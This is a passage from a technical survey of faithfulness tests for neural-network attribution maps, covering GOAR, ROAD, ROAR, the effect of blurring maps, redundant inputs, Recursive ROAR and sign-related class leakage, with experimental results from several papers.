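Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, think ROAR and ROAD share a deeper fault: they remove information one pixel at a time. If images have just two pixels, with one class at (1, 1) and the other at (−1, −1), setting the first pixel to zero gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). A retrained network can still tell the classes apart by the second pixel, so accuracy doesn't drop until both pixels are removed, whichever one the explanation ranked first.

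GOAR treats the attribution map as a direction and moves the image in the opposite direction. If the map for the first class is (1, 1), subtracting it moves the image to (0, 0). Subtracting the other class's map, (−1, −1), also moves its image to (0, 0). The two images are now identical, so no network can tell them apart. A map that pointed in another direction would have left the images different.

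The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map v for each image x.
2. Move the image to x − v, with v scaled to a chosen strength.
3. Add a little noise and use a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into realistic ones, to clean up the result.
4. Train a new network on the moved images and count how many it gets wrong.

The third step is there because subtracting a map leaves faint traces of it in the image, and a new network can learn to use them. This is also class information leakage, even though the image has no holes. When Park and colleagues skipped the step, every attribution method scored worse than the random baseline, and the retrained networks had learned grid-like patterns unrelated to the original images. The count in the last step is cumulative because moving the images too far makes the classes distinguishable again, as in the two-pixel example,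 where subtracting twice the map swaps the classes.

Park and colleagues tested GOAR on artificial data with 64 inputs, where one class is centred on all ones and the other on all minus ones. They took the network's gradient, which points in the right direction, and added increasing amounts of random noise. GOAR's scores got worse as the noise increased, while ROAR and ROAD gave every version almost the same score. This is weaker evidence against ROAR than it seems, because all 64 inputs matter equally here. No ranking of them is better than any other, so a test of rankings should give every ranking the same score.

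They also used OpenXAI, which includes models simple enough for the correct importances to be known. On three tabular datasets, they compared each benchmark's scores with six measures of how closely the maps match the correct answer. GOAR's scores correlated positively with these measures in all 18 cases (0.15 to 1.00). ROAR's correlated negatively in all 18 (−0.37 to −0.92), so more accurate maps tended to get worse ROAR scores.

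This is the best evidence for GOAR, but part of the agreement may come from the test's design. The model here is a logistic regression, so the correct answer is its list of weights, and the gradient points in the same direction as those weights. Moving the input along the gradient is also the quickest way to change the model's output. Integrated Gradients returns shares of credit that add up to a change in the output, and subtracting those from pixel values has no obvious meaning. GOAR ranked the plain gradient and SmoothGrad highest on both image and table data, as expected from a test that treats every map as a direction.

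On real images of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 objects, GOAR separated the methods clearly, while ROAR and a retrained version of ROAD scored them close together and below random. That experiment had no correct answer to check against, so the clear separation doesn't show that GOAR's ranking is right. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank pixels, which is how most people use a heatmap. GOAR also needs a diffusion model for each kind of data, and like ROAR it measures how new networks behave.

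### ROAD in 2026

ROAD is part of Quantus, a popular software package for scoring explanations, and researchers often use it as the careful alternative to older removal tests. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, cites it as a response to the problems of filling removed areas with a fixed value.

Some papers rely on its consistency more than the original results justify. *H-Sets* (2026) and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) test only the order that removes the most important pixels first, on the grounds that the opposite order gives the same results. In the original results, the correlation between the two orders was only 0.58 on CIFAR-10, and there was none on Food-101. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests both orders and adds a separate deletion test that fills the removed pixels with the average colour.

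When papers publish results for both removal orders, the two don't always agree. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) tested nine methods on satellite images of burnt land, and both orders gave the same ranking, with the paper's own method first. It presents ROAD as a way to reduce some of the side effects of removal. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compared ten methods on ImageNet. On one of its three networks, Guided Integrated Gradients came third when the most important pixels were removed first and ninth when the least important were. The paper's headline ROAD score is the difference between the two results, which hides such disagreements. Its own method had the best headline score on all three networks, but a rival was slightly ahead on two of them when the most important pixels were removed first.

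Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, provide some of the independent checking that ROAD needs. They tested it on three worthless maps, including one that assigns 0.5 to every pixel except two. Average Drop, an older metric, gave this map a score comparable to those of real methods, but ROAD gave all three maps low scores. They then trained networks to recognise simple shapes on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* pictures. The backgrounds were unrelated to the classes, so an accurate map should mark the shape. ROAD tracked the quality of the maps better than Average Drop did.

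They also found that ROAD can't distinguish a map that highlights a small spot from one that spreads high values over most of the image if both rank the pixels in the same order, because ROAD uses only that order. When they raised all the values in one map to the power of 1/8, which makes faint areas look bright, its ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Their own metric, ARCC, combines ROAD with a penalty for large highlighted areas and a check that the map stays similar when the method runs again on the highlighted part of the image. The same change lowered the map's ARCC score from 0.83 to 0.63.

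## Blurring an attribution map improves its score

Blurring an attribution map replaces each importance value with a weighted average of the values around it. Anyone can do this to a finished map without running the model or seeing the image. Song and colleagues found that blurring almost always improves the map's score, both under ROAR and under ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels so that the gaps are hard to see. They first posted the result in 2023 and revised the paper for a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference.

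### What the inequality rules out

By the data processing inequality, information about the model can't grow on the way from the map to the blurred map. Let Z be the model and the method that explains it, X the image, A the map and B the edited map. Then

I(Z; B given X) ≤ I(Z; A given X)

The comparison must hold the image fixed ("given X") because the image influences both the map and the damaged picture that ROAR makes from it, so the two would be related even if the map didn't depend on the model. The inequality also covers anything made from only the edited map and the image, such as the mask or the image with its holes filled.

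ROAR's score instead depends on how much the filled image reveals about the class, which the inequality does not limit. An edit to the attribution map that can only lose information about the model may still remove more information about the class from the image, and this improves the ROAR score.

In 2023, Song and colleagues conjectured that an edit could do both at once. The revised paper proves it with a two-coin example.

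### Two coins

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, each independently black or white with equal probability, and the correct label is the color of the first pixel. Half of the models use only the first pixel, and the other half use only the second. A faithful attribution map marks the pixel that the model uses, so it carries one bit of information about the model.

Now edit the map by throwing it away and always marking the first pixel. The edited map is the same for every model, so it carries no information about any of them. ROAR removes the marked pixel and trains a new network on the other one:

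| The model uses | Accuracy after removal, honest map | Accuracy after removal, edited map |
|---|---|---|
| The first pixel | 50% | 50% |
| The second pixel | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 75% | 50% |

A lower ROAR score is better, so the edited map gets the better score. But it is wrong for half of the models, which use only the second pixel and are unaffected by changes to the first. These models predict the label no better than chance, and ROAR penalises the accurate map for showing that they rely on the second pixel.

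The edit in this example improves the score only because it happens to mark the pixel that matters for the label. An edit that always marked the second pixel would also remove all information about the model, but it would get the worst possible score. The example therefore shows that an edit can improve the score while removing information about the model, but experiments are needed to find out whether an ordinary blur does this on real images.

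### The blurring experiments

Song and colleagues used three image collections: CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 kinds of bird). They tested nine rankings, most of them squared versions of familiar methods such as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. This gave 81 combinations, and they averaged each result over five runs.

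They tried two edits, a very mild Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel and max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest value in the 3-by-3 block around it, so that every peak spreads to its neighbours. The table shows how often each edit lowered accuracy and so improved the score.

| Edit | ROAR | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |
| Max-pooling | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

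These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the 81 comparisons are not independent. For each map, the pixels removed at the 10% level are also removed at 30% and 50%, and several of the maps come from the same gradients. The counts also show only the direction of the change. Its size varied considerably and was largest on the bird dataset, where the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet instead of the random weights specified in ROAR. Still, two different edits moved the score in the same direction on three datasets, which is hard to attribute to chance.

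The edits had no consistent effect on only one method, Grad-CAM, which weights the coarse feature maps from a late layer of the network by their gradients and enlarges the result to image size. The exception fits the explanation, because a Grad-CAM map is already blurry and a mild filter hardly changes which pixels rank highest.

Blurring doesn't seem to lower accuracy only by making the mask less informative. The shape of the removed area can reveal the class, and blurring rounds off that shape. But if that were the whole explanation, blurring should help much less under ROAD, whose filler hides the holes, and it helped slightly more often there. ROAD may even increase the benefit of blurring, because averaging the neighbours nearly restores a single isolated pixel but can't restore the middle of a large hole.

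Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues (2021) had already noticed the effect in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. Their method, InputIBA, adds noise to the input and looks for the pixels that must stay clear to preserve the prediction. When they ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, the methods fell into two groups. Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and a variant of SHAP were in the worse group, where accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were gone. InputIBA was in the better group, but slightly behind Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps. They suspected smoothness was the reason, so they smoothed InputIBA's maps, and the difference disappeared.

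This was a small gap between methods that all did well, so the experiment doesn't show that smoothing would have made the other group do well too. But it suggests that a narrow lead on ROAR means little. Zhang and colleagues reported the smoothed version separately, as a test of their hypothesis. A less scrupulous developer could have published it as the method, and readers would have had no reason to object.

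### Scattered pixels against a rectangle

The most telling result involves no explanation method. Song and colleagues removed pixels from the bird photographs at random, either individually across the whole picture or as a single rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
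| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neither uses any information about the model, yet at 90% removal their results differ by more than 56 percentage points. If someone submitted the rectangle to a ROAR benchmark as an attribution method, it would far outscore the usual random baseline.

When the missing pixels are scattered, the remaining pixels around each one show roughly what it was, so the network receives something like a grainy picture of the whole bird. Deleting a rectangle removes those neighbouring pixels too.

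Part of the gap arises because a rectangle that covers half of a picture or more always covers the centre, where photographers tend to put the bird. The rectangle's location is therefore not really random, even though its details are. This matters less at 10%, where the rectangle can miss the bird altogether, but removing a rectangle still lowers accuracy by almost ten points more than removing scattered pixels does.

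### Total variation

To measure how clumped a mask is, Song and colleagues used total variation, a standard quantity in image processing. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In its common form, for a mask m with rows i and columns j, it is

TV(m) = Σ |m(i+1, j) − m(i, j)| + |m(i, j+1) − m(i, j)|

If m is 1 for a removed pixel and 0 for a kept one, the total variation is the number of places where a removed pixel touches a kept one. It is 40 for a hundred removed pixels in a 10-by-10 square, and 400 if the same hundred pixels are scattered so that none of them touch.

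The researchers then plotted total variation against ROAR accuracy for the attribution methods without blurring and fitted a straight line. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Share of pixels removed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

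So someone who knew only how clumped each method's masks were could have predicted most of the ROAR ranking without training a single network.

This correlation alone doesn't show that smoothness affects the score. It covers only a handful of methods, and those with smoother maps may really be more faithful, in which case their higher ROAR scores would be deserved. Two other results make that explanation less plausible: blurring a given map improves its score, as predicted, and the rectangle scores very well without being faithful to anything. Total variation is therefore a confounder, a third factor that affects the score and has to be accounted for before anyone can read the score as faithfulness.

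### Can a map lose information and become more faithful?

Blurring an attribution map can make it more accurate, and this is the main weakness in the argument from the data processing inequality. Suppose three neighbouring pixels each have a true importance of 5, and a noisy method reports 8, 2 and 5. Averaging them gives 5, 5 and 5. This loses information, because nobody can recover the original numbers from the average, but it corrects the two values that were wrong.

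The opposite case is just as damaging. Reversing a perfect ranking preserves all its information about the model, just as Carol's consistent lies preserved the information about the coin, but it produces the worst possible explanation. The inequality is about what someone with unlimited skill could work out from a map, whereas people use maps by looking at the bright parts. The blogger lydianottingham relays a similar point from Xu and colleagues that deciphering encrypted text adds no information in the strict sense, yet makes the text far more useful for making predictions.

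Blurring does use outside knowledge, because it assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar importance. This is an assumption about images, so it isn't information about the model in the sense the inequality uses. If the assumption holds for the model, blurring can make a noisy map more accurate.

There is some evidence that it often is true. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced much of the speckle in gradient maps to the steps in which a network shrinks its internal images. These steps leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and the pattern appears even in untrained networks, so it can't reflect anything the network has learned. Their method, FORGrad, filters the fine detail out of the gradient. They scored it with a removal test that does not retrain the network, in which higher is better:

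| Method (on a ResNet-50) | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Filtering the finished maps, which is closer to what Song and colleagues did, also helped, though less than filtering the gradients.

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether this score has the same bias as ROAR by scoring 1,000 random maps with a single soft blob and 1,000 with the same values scattered. On the half of the test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first, where lower is better, the scattered maps got 0.138 and the blobs 0.205. This is the reverse of what happens under ROAR. Presumably scattered holes do more to disrupt a network that wasn't trained on images with holes, while clumped holes remove more of what a new network could learn from. Whatever the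 reason, a bias toward blobs can't explain SmoothGrad's rise from 0.23 to 0.37.

FORGrad chooses its filter strength by trying many and keeping the one that scores highest on the same test the table reports. The researchers used separate images for the choice and the final scoring, which guards against overfitting to particular images but not to the test itself. A second metric, which correlates importance with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed.

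Better support comes from an experiment that removes nothing. If a gradient is accurate, it should predict how the output changes when the input changes slightly:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

Filtered gradients predicted these changes almost as well as the original gradients did, and much better than shuffled gradients or noise. The detail that filtering removed evidently contributed little to the predictions, but this result does not show whether filtering has any benefit.

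Other work gives mixed evidence on smoothing. Sarpong and Commey describe a result by Yeh and colleagues on infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts and the change that actually occurs. Under certain conditions, smoothing doesn't increase infidelity, and in practice it often lowers it. However, Yeh and colleagues smooth by averaging the maps of many nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does. This requires running the model again on each input, which can add new information, so the result doesn't apply to blurring a finished map. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that even this kind of smoothing may make an explanation clearer by making it less faithful to the original model.

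The 76 out of 81 result can't show that ROAR rewards worse explanations, because some of the blurred maps may well have been better ones. This objection doesn't apply to the rectangle, which has no noisy estimate of the model to clean up and still beats scattered pixels by a wide margin. It doesn't apply to the two-coin example either, since the edited map there is false about half of the models. In their revised abstract, Song and colleagues claim that a better ROAR ranking is not by itself evidence that a map carries more information about the model. This claim is more careful than the one in the 2023 version, and the evidence fully supports it.

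### Why the 2019 winners removed whole objects

In the original ROAR experiment, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat all the other methods by a wide margin. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Neither method was constrained to remove whole objects, and the researchers left it to future work to explain why this happens and why it helps.

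The random rectangle probably scores well because a hole the size of an object has low total variation, which goes with good ROAR scores whether or not the map is faithful. Removing the rectangle left 5.33% accuracy on CUB-200, while removing the same share of pixels using VarGrad on the plain gradient left 9.23% on Birdsnap. The photographs and the training of the networks differed, so these figures can't be ranked against each other, but it is still uncomfortable that a blank rectangle scores close to the best method in the study.

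SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad probably produce clumps because they ignore the sign of the gradient. Gradients at neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs. Ordinary SmoothGrad keeps the sign, so ranking pixels from most positive to most negative can scatter an object's pixels between the top and bottom of the ranking. Ignoring the sign keeps them together. Averaging over noisy copies alone doesn't seem to explain the clumps. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies fine detail and that averaging over altered inputs suppresses it, but SmoothGrad averages the same 15 maps as the other two methods and did worse than random.

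The bias is probably not the only reason the winners won. A small clump has to be in the right place to do much damage. In the FORGrad experiment, where random blobs had no advantage, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad still scored twice as high as the plain gradient before any filtering. They seem to be good at finding objects the network uses, and ROAR then exaggerates their lead because each object is a single clump of pixels. It is hard to tell how much ROAR exaggerates the lead without a fairer baseline, such as random clumps with the same total variation as VarGrad's masks.

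The bias toward smooth maps does little to explain the other famous result of 2019, that basic methods scored worse than random pixels. Random pixels are very scattered, so they don't benefit from this bias. Leakage through the shape of the mask is a better candidate explanation.

### What to report

Song and colleagues advise against ranking attribution methods by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, though they don't want people to abandon these benchmarks. They recommend publishing the total variation of the maps next to the score so that readers can see whether the best-scoring method is also the smoothest. They add that some of what ROAR measures comes from the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the explanation.

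Computing total variation requires no training, and reporting it would have been useful in 2019. But it only flags the problem, because if the smoothest method ranks first, readers still can't tell whether smoothness explains the ranking. Adding a random rectangle to the baselines would help more. If a method can't beat a blank rectangle of the same size, its information about the model adds little to its score.

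*READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video, comes close to this practice. It reports how concentrated and how contiguous each method's maps are, and it includes two controls that ignore the model, one random and one that favours the centre of the frame. The centre control is sensible because much of the rectangle's score seems to come from covering the middle of the picture.

Song and colleagues experimented only on images, where neighbouring pixels reveal a lot about a missing one. A missing word is harder to guess from the words on either side, so clumping may matter less in text, or matter differently. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* raises a related concern about language models. It argues that removal scores can be unfair when methods spread their importance values differently, because the test then removes more information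 for one method than for another. It proposes adjusting for the expected loss of information before comparing the methods.

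## Information that survives removal: redundant inputs and negative scores

A network trained on images with scattered missing pixels can estimate each one from its neighbours. Tables and texts also repeat information, so a retrained model can use another copy of what ROAR deleted. Hooker and colleagues had acknowledged this problem for decision stumps.

### Two copies of the answer

Suppose a table has ten columns. Columns A and B are exact copies of the label, which is "yes" half the time, and the other eight columns are noise. A model trained on this table happens to use only column A, so a correct attribution map gives A all the importance.

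After ROAR deletes column A, it trains a new model, which learns to use column B and is right every time. Because accuracy doesn't change, the map that correctly marked column A as important looks worthless.

Deleting more columns helps only by luck, because the correct map gives the other nine columns an importance of zero. Their order is therefore arbitrary, and column B might be deleted next or last. A map that splits the importance between A and B is wrong about the model, whose answers don't depend on B. But with that map, ROAR deletes both copies first, and accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible score. Someone could game ROAR by starting with a correct map and spreading its importance over every column correlated with the important ones.

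Real tables often contain columns that nearly duplicate information in other columns. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, ran ROAR on a table of electron collisions from the CERN physics laboratory and on another of house prices in Bangalore. The collision table has 16 columns, but only eight are independent, because physicists calculate the others from them. As more columns were deleted, the retrained models' errors grew almost linearly. Deleting the columns that Integrated Gradients or SHAP ranked highest raised the error about as much as deleting lower-ranked ones.

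Hama and colleagues give two possible reasons. Either the methods failed to find the important columns, or the remaining columns replaced the missing ones. ROAR can't distinguish between them. The second reason looks more likely for the collisions, because in a test without retraining, both methods did far better than random orders at finding columns that changed the model's predictions.

### Recursive ROAR

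Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, proposed a repair called Recursive ROAR and tried it on text:

1. Train a classifier and compute the importance of every token.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens in each text with a neutral placeholder.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and compute the importances again, this time for the new classifier.
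4. Mask another 10%, and continue until nothing is left.

If we delete one column per round in the table example, column A goes first. The second model relies on column B, so a correct method now marks B, and deleting it in the second round lowers accuracy to 50%. The researchers' own example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Ordinary ROAR masks "great" and then "movie", but the second sentence still shows that the review is positive. If the importances are recomputed each round, "liked" should rank highest once "great" is masked.

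Madsen and colleagues tested Recursive ROAR on the artificial data from the original ROAR paper, where any of four informative features can replace the others. Hooker and colleagues had avoided the redundancy problem in that paper by setting the removal orders by hand, whereas Madsen and colleagues used the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first, and ordinary ROAR gave a worse one.

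This is limited evidence about faithfulness because, as in the original toy test, the "correct" order describes the data rather than the model.

The main study covered eight datasets and two kinds of classifier: an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It summarised each result as

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) ÷ (area between the random curve and the floor)

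The curves show performance as more tokens disappear, and the floor is performance with every token masked. A method that does no better than random gets 0%, and one that reaches the floor immediately gets 100%. Some of the results, in percent:

| Dataset and classifier | Attention | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, LSTM | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| Film-review sentences, RoBERTa | not tested | 26.1 | 32.9 |
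| Logical relation of two sentences, LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| Logical relation of two sentences, RoBERTa | not tested | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes in hospital records, LSTM | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| Diabetes in hospital records, RoBERTa | not tested | 57.9 | 26.1 |

No method is best in every case. Integrated Gradients is the best of the three for the LSTM on film reviews, but it is worse than random for the same type of network on sentence pairs, even though it needs about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people have to measure faithfulness again for each task and model.

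Redundancy had a large effect on the results for the hospital records, which average more than 2,000 tokens and contain repeated information. On this dataset, ordinary ROAR could not distinguish the gradient from an unfaithful method, but Recursive ROAR gave the gradient a score above 57% for both classifiers.

Masking 10% of tokens at a time is a shortcut that leaves some redundant copies of information in the input. On a set of artificial stories with questions, RoBERTa still scored 65% after the 10% of tokens ranked highest by the gradient (about 30) were masked in one step. It scored 30% after only ten tokens were masked one by one, with a new classifier trained after each. The published scores are therefore probably too low, perhaps by different amounts for different methods.

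### The retrained network is not the one people wanted explained

Recursive ROAR deals with redundancy by explaining a new model in every round, so after the first round, none of the maps describes the original classifier.

All tests that retrain have this problem. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the retrained network a surrogate and warn that conclusions drawn from it might not hold for the original. They don't hold in the table example, where the original model uses column A and the retrained one uses column B.

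How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone choosing an explanation method for a type of network can reasonably test it on several networks of that type, and Madsen and colleagues say their 2021 results are about architectures. But a bank checking the one model that approves its loans can't use results about an architecture in general.

Jain and colleagues also have evidence that suggests two networks with the same architecture and training data can rely on partly different parts of an image. They took a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a set, and deleted the patches that LIME ranked highest. The network's predictions changed fastest when they used its own LIME map, and more slowly when they used a map made for a network that differed only in its random start.

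Vision transformers can be tested without retraining, because researchers can leave a patch out of the input without replacing it. Jain and colleagues checked whether the network first needs training on incomplete images by training new copies with a random half of the patches missing. This training greatly changed the behaviour of ResNet-50, an older type of network that needs something in place of the missing patches. It made little difference to the transformer, so a removal test can use the original transformer directly.

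For text, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid retraining by training the model in advance to handle missing tokens. Half of each training batch consists of whole texts, and the other half has a random share of its tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. Hase and colleagues had used a few fixed shares. The test then recomputes importances after each round of masking, as Recursive ROAR does, but uses the same model throughout.

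Across 16 datasets, this training did not lower accuracy on whole texts. The researchers also ran a statistical test that compares the model's internal activity on masked texts and on texts of the kind it trained on. Masked texts mostly passed the test with the specially trained models but often failed it with ordinary ones. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs but, as the researchers say, it can never prove that an input is familiar.

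Scores were higher under the new test. On film-review sentences, the gradient's score rose from 26.1% under Recursive ROAR to 40.4%. Madsen and colleagues write that their approach "drastically outperforms" the old one on faithfulness, but acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the models differ. Higher scores alone don't make a test better. The better argument for this one is that it tests the model people will use. Its drawback, as with Hase and colleagues' repair, is that developers have to plan for it during training.

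*F-Fidelity* follows the same principle. It adjusts the model once, on random masks unrelated to the explanation, so the model cannot learn which masks go with which class.

### How negative scores leak the class

Some methods give negative scores to inputs that count against the predicted class. In the 2023 tests on film-review sentences, Integrated Gradients scored 45.3% when Madsen and colleagues ignored the sign and 105.6% when they used it. A score above 100% is possible because deleting only the supporting words leaves the opposing words, which push the model to the wrong answer, and this is worse than guessing.

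Retraining reverses the effect, because a new model can learn what the remaining words mean. For example, in a set of 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, the word "bad" might appear in 60 of the negative reviews and 40 of the positive ones ("not bad at all"). A classifier that uses only whether this word appears is right 60% of the time.

A correct map marks "bad" as evidence for the label in the negative reviews and against it in the positive ones. ROAR deletes the word from the negative reviews and leaves it in the positive ones, so a retrained classifier can treat "bad" as a sure sign of a positive review. It correctly classifies the 40 positive reviews that contain the word. It labels the other 160 negative and is right about 100 of them, so its accuracy is 70%. The word carried 0.03 bits of information about the label before the deletion and carries 0.24 bits after it.

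Madsen and colleagues described this kind of leak in 2021. Cai and colleagues later named it the Sign issue and made it their main explanation for ROAR's strange results on images. They prove that a feature shared between classes becomes more informative in this way if the feature is more common than the class. Some such assumption is necessary, because if "bad" appeared in 60 negative reviews and only 20 positive ones, ROAR's deletion would lower the accuracy a model could get from the word from 70% to 60%.

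In an image, it seems odd that part of the object should count against the right class. Cai and colleagues show how this can happen even when the part supports the class. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total. Say there are two classes, bicycle and motorbike, and both logits are 0, so each class has a probability of 0.50. The wheels add 0.5 to the bicycle logit and 1.0 to the motorbike logit:

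P(bicycle) = e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + e^1.0) = 1.65 ÷ (1.65 + 2.72) = 0.38

The wheels are evidence for a bicycle but stronger evidence for a motorbike, so they lower the probability of "bicycle" from 0.50 to 0.38. The pedals may still make "bicycle" the most probable class. An accurate map of how each part affects the probability of "bicycle" gives the pedals a positive score and the wheels a negative one, so ROAR deletes the pedals and leaves the wheels in the images used to train the new network.

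In one handwritten 7 in Cai and colleagues' extended paper, the pixels with negative scores form a 1, and in a 9 they form a 4. A retrained network can learn which digit such remaining pixels come from.

Hama and colleagues did not find the same problem in their tabular datasets. They expected a ranking that used the sign to do clearly worse under ROAR than one that ignored it, and were surprised when it did nearly as well. This is only weak evidence against the Sign issue, because ROAR could hardly distinguish any rankings on those datasets.

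### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to rank inputs by the size of their scores and ignore the sign, so that ROAR removes inputs with large negative scores as well as those with large positive ones. Cai and colleagues call this |ROAR|. Squaring a map produces the same ranking, and in 2019 squaring single maps had helped the basic methods only a little. The sign issue therefore seems to explain part of the failure, but not the huge lead of that year's winners. Ranking by size also does not solve the redundancy problem.

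Cai and colleagues prefer keep-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues had called KAR and dismissed, and they rename it KEAR. This test also eases the redundancy problem, because a map no longer has to mark every copy of the information.

The third repair limits the retraining. KAFT ("keep and fine-tune") starts from the explained network and trains it a little further on the reduced images. KAFT-C changes only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and is about 100 times faster than KEAR. Because the earlier layers stay frozen, KAFT-C is also a better answer to the objection that the test measures a different network.

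Freezing those layers brings back some of the distribution shift that retraining was supposed to remove. After random deletion of 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs, fully retrained networks reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 19.1% under KAFT-C. Adjusting the final layer evidently can't undo most of the damage. A low KAFT-C score may mean that the map kept the wrong pixels, or that it kept the right ones but the filler around them disrupted the frozen layers.

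### What the new tests found

Cai and colleagues compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs of ten classes). The table gives accuracy after full retraining with a tenth of the pixels left. ROAR keeps the lowest-ranked tenth, so lower accuracy is better, and KEAR keeps the highest-ranked tenth, so higher accuracy is better.

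| Ranking | MNIST, ROAR | MNIST, KEAR | CIFAR-10, ROAR | CIFAR-10, KEAR | STL-10, ROAR | STL-10, KEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Gradient | 88.9 | 94.4 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 97.3 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.0 | 99.0 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

Under ROAR, every method is worse than random, as in 2019, though Integrated Gradients nearly ties with random on STL-10. Under KEAR, every method beats random, and Integrated Gradients comes first each time. Its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

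SmoothGrad's results on CIFAR-10 show that a good KEAR score can mean very little. Networks retrained on only the tenth of pixels it ranks highest reach 83.5% accuracy, 20 points above a random ranking, but networks retrained on the tenth it ranks lowest reach 84.2%. SmoothGrad's ranking therefore does not separate the information these networks use from the rest. They may be using the shape of the mask.

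Cai and colleagues accept that KEAR and ROAR are more informative together, and say that for a good method the top pixels should give higher accuracy than the bottom ones. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, only Integrated Gradients passes this test. On MNIST all three methods pass, but Integrated Gradients has the smallest gap, at 2 points compared with 8 for SmoothGrad. The gap is small partly because its KEAR score is already as high as the original network's accuracy, and partly because of the leftover 1s and 4s.

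For their main comparison, the researchers combine KAFT-C with a deletion test that ranks pixels by the size of their scores and also adjusts only the final layer. They vary the share of deleted pixels from 10% to 90% and measure the area between the two accuracy curves, which is roughly the average gap in percentage points. They run this on the small collections and on two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and SwinT (a type of vision transformer).

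| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.01 | −1.44 | −0.41 | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.48 | 5.24 | 0.92 | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.48 | 20.03 | 21.67 | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | not tested | not tested | not tested | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients leads by a wide margin on the small datasets but performs very poorly on SwinT. The smoothed version, which adds noise to the images along the path from the baseline, scores 30.05 on SwinT.

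Cai and colleagues suggest two causes for the collapse. The output may be flat along most of the path, so the average gradient reflects little of the part where it changes, or the effects of different inputs may cancel. Their example of cancellation is f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)². On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are always equal, so both gradients are zero and both inputs get a score of zero. Yet setting either one back to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Noise moves the path off the diagonal, so the gradients are no longer zero.

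### Is the new score right because the expected method wins?

Before giving any results, Cai and colleagues state that, on theoretical grounds, Integrated Gradients should beat SmoothGrad, which should beat the plain gradient. They then report that KEAR and related scores "match the theoretically grounded expectation". They had distrusted ROAR because it did not produce this order. So part of their case for the new score is that it puts the method they expected to win in first place.

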